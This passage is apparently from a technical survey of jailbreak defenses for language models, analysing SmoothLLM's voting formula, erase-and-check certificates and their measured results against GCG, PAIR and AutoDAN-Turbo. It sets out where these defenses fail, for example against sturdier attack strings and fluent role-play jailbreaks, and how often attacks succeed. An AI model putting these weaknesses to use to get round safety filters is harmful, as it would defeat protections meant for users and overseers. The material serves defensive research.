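1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Have a separate judge decide whether each response complies with a harmful request.
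4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the responses that agrees with it.

The defense relies on attack strings being fragile. GCG, an automated attack, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the open model Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM lowered both rates below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in them. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. The changes also make harmless prompts harder for the model to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

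Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM itself, using a smoothed stand-in that has gradients, and found this attack no stronger than the ordinary one. As with the random image defenses, the attack may have been too weak to show how robust the defense is.

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. The formula assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string have changed. Let a be the probability that a random copy changes at least k of them. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies do, so

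P(defense succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, with N even.

Take a prompt of 100 characters, half of them the attack string, and replace ten characters in each copy with different ones. The result depends heavily on k:

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | One copy | Vote over 10 | Vote over 20 |
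|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 92% |
| 6 | 37% | 29% | 17% |

If the attack string can survive one more change, the vote hurts the defense instead of helping it, and adding copies makes the result worse.

### A bound that depends on the attack

The theorem for Gaussian smoothing covers every change within the certified radius and needs only vote shares that the defender can estimate by running the classifier. SmoothLLM's formula covers only attack strings that stop working when k characters change. The attacker chooses the string, and a defender who receives a prompt does not know k or whether the prompt contains an attack string.

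The assumption that enough random changes will stop the attack also contains most of the conclusion. The formula calculates how often a vote will include enough of those changes. The evidence that real attacks are fragile comes from testing known attacks, the same kind of evidence that supports a heuristic defense. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and use the formula to choose N and q.

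Later tests found that the assumption is not strictly true. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in attack strings and measured how often the attacks still worked. Success declined gradually and did not drop to zero at some value of k. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

attack success after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

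which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. The probability a in the formula is then multiplied by 1 − ε. In their worked case, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts ε = 5%. The fitted curve gives k = 6, and they recommend ten copies.

This is more realistic, but ε still describes known attacks, and they note that a sturdier attack would need a higher k. They also estimate ε as an average over many attack strings, but the formula treats every copy of a given string as an independent trial with that probability. Suppose 5% of strings survive any amount of change and the rest never do. The average is 5%, and for their settings the formula gives a defense success rate above 99.9%. But every copy of a surviving string succeeds, so the defense can't stop more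 than 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first disrupt each copy and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Their theorem applies to any defense that votes over random copies. If one copy leads to a refusal with probability a, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

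a ≥ ½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

With ten copies and ε = 5%, a has to be at least 89%. This is correct as a statement about votes, but it puts no lower limit on a for an unknown attack. To connect a to the amount of disruption, the paper assumes that a rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that changes. The guarantee claimed in the title therefore again depends on how attacks respond to noise.

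*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a forerunner of the repair step. This defense takes a vote over the model's responses to paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites of the prompt. It has no certificate because, as with random image transformations, there is no known minimum overlap between the rewrites of two similar prompts.

A deletion certificate would not require assumptions about the attack. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request on every randomly shortened copy. If an attacker inserts r tokens and each token is deleted with probability p, a copy loses all the inserted tokens with probability p^r. Refusals stay in the majority as long as p^r is above one half. For 20 inserted tokens, p has to be at least 96.6%, which leaves about one token in 29, and few requests would still be recognizable. *Provable Defense Framework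 for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) studies random removal for chat models, where the system's instructions and formatting have to stay intact. Any certificate that works by hiding the attacker's tokens has to trade the length of the attacks it covers against the readability of the remaining text.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain a guarantee for 20 added tokens without using random noise or voting. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

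Suppose a harmful request has eight tokens, an attacker appends three more, and d is 5. The method checks the 11-token prompt and the versions with 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 tokens. The 8-token version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the method is certain to block the attacked prompt, whatever the three added tokens are. If the attacker appends six tokens, the method never checks the original request, so the guarantee no longer applies.

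Like a certified radius, the guarantee covers only attacks within a set limit, and it assumes nothing about how the added tokens work. It is also easy to measure, because the share of harmful requests that the filter flags without an attack is a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check blocks under any attack within the limit. This certified detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter. It was 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, though a perfect score on 120 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 97.5%.

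The cost depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. For a 50-token prompt, the number of filter runs is:

| The attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | About 18 million |

In tests with DistilBERT, covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while covering six separate tokens took 28 seconds.

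Every extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 811 checks would block 56%. The measured rates were much lower, because the versions of one prompt resemble each other and DistilBERT's training included shortened harmless prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method blocked 3% of harmless prompts. With DistilBERT it blocked about 2%, and no more than that when it covered a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues don't certify harmless prompts against attack, since nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful.

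A randomized version checks only some of the shortened prompts. With 30% of them checked, it detected over 90% of GCG attacks in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no certificate. The proof relies on checking the one version that equals the original request, and the random selection includes that version only about 30% of the time. The high detection rate therefore depends on the filter also catching other versions, which it may not do for a different attack.

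### Jailbreaks in fluent language

Both SmoothLLM's formula and the erase-and-check guarantee deal with strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Many jailbreaks instead reword the request in ordinary language. Lin, Niu and colleagues compared defenses on Vicuna against GCG and two attacks that produce fluent prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. The last column gives Vicuna's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions:

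| Defense | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, adapted to the defense | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the GCG attacks but only about half of the PAIR attacks. Erase-and-check did much better against PAIR, although its certificate does not cover reworded requests. But it also halved the share of instructions that Vicuna followed. Because erase-and-check passes accepted prompts to the model unchanged, it probably blocked about half of the harmless prompts that Vicuna would have handled correctly. Kumar and colleagues measured only 2% to 3% on their own harmless prompts, so the false refusal rate depends strongly on the filter and the test set.

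Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six newer models with 100 fluent jailbreaks, most collected from public sources. Without a defense, four of the models refused all 100, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24, and IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
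| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Average of all six models | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Neither defense made much difference on average, and erase-and-check gave the same average whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. These results are consistent with both proofs, because a role-play scenario still makes sense after a few characters change, and erasing its last words does not uncover a plain harmful request.

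Pratap and colleagues attribute the 14-point rise for Phi-4 to SmoothLLM itself, and suggest that the character noise weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise is the largest of 30 comparisons and its p-value of about 0.03 isn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The measured success rate for DeepSeek-R1 also rose, from 0% to 11%, under erase-and-check, which only blocks prompts and so can't make a model comply with more of them. Differences between runs, errors by the automated judge or a fault in the test setup must have caused that rise, and any of these could also have contributed to the rise for Phi-4.
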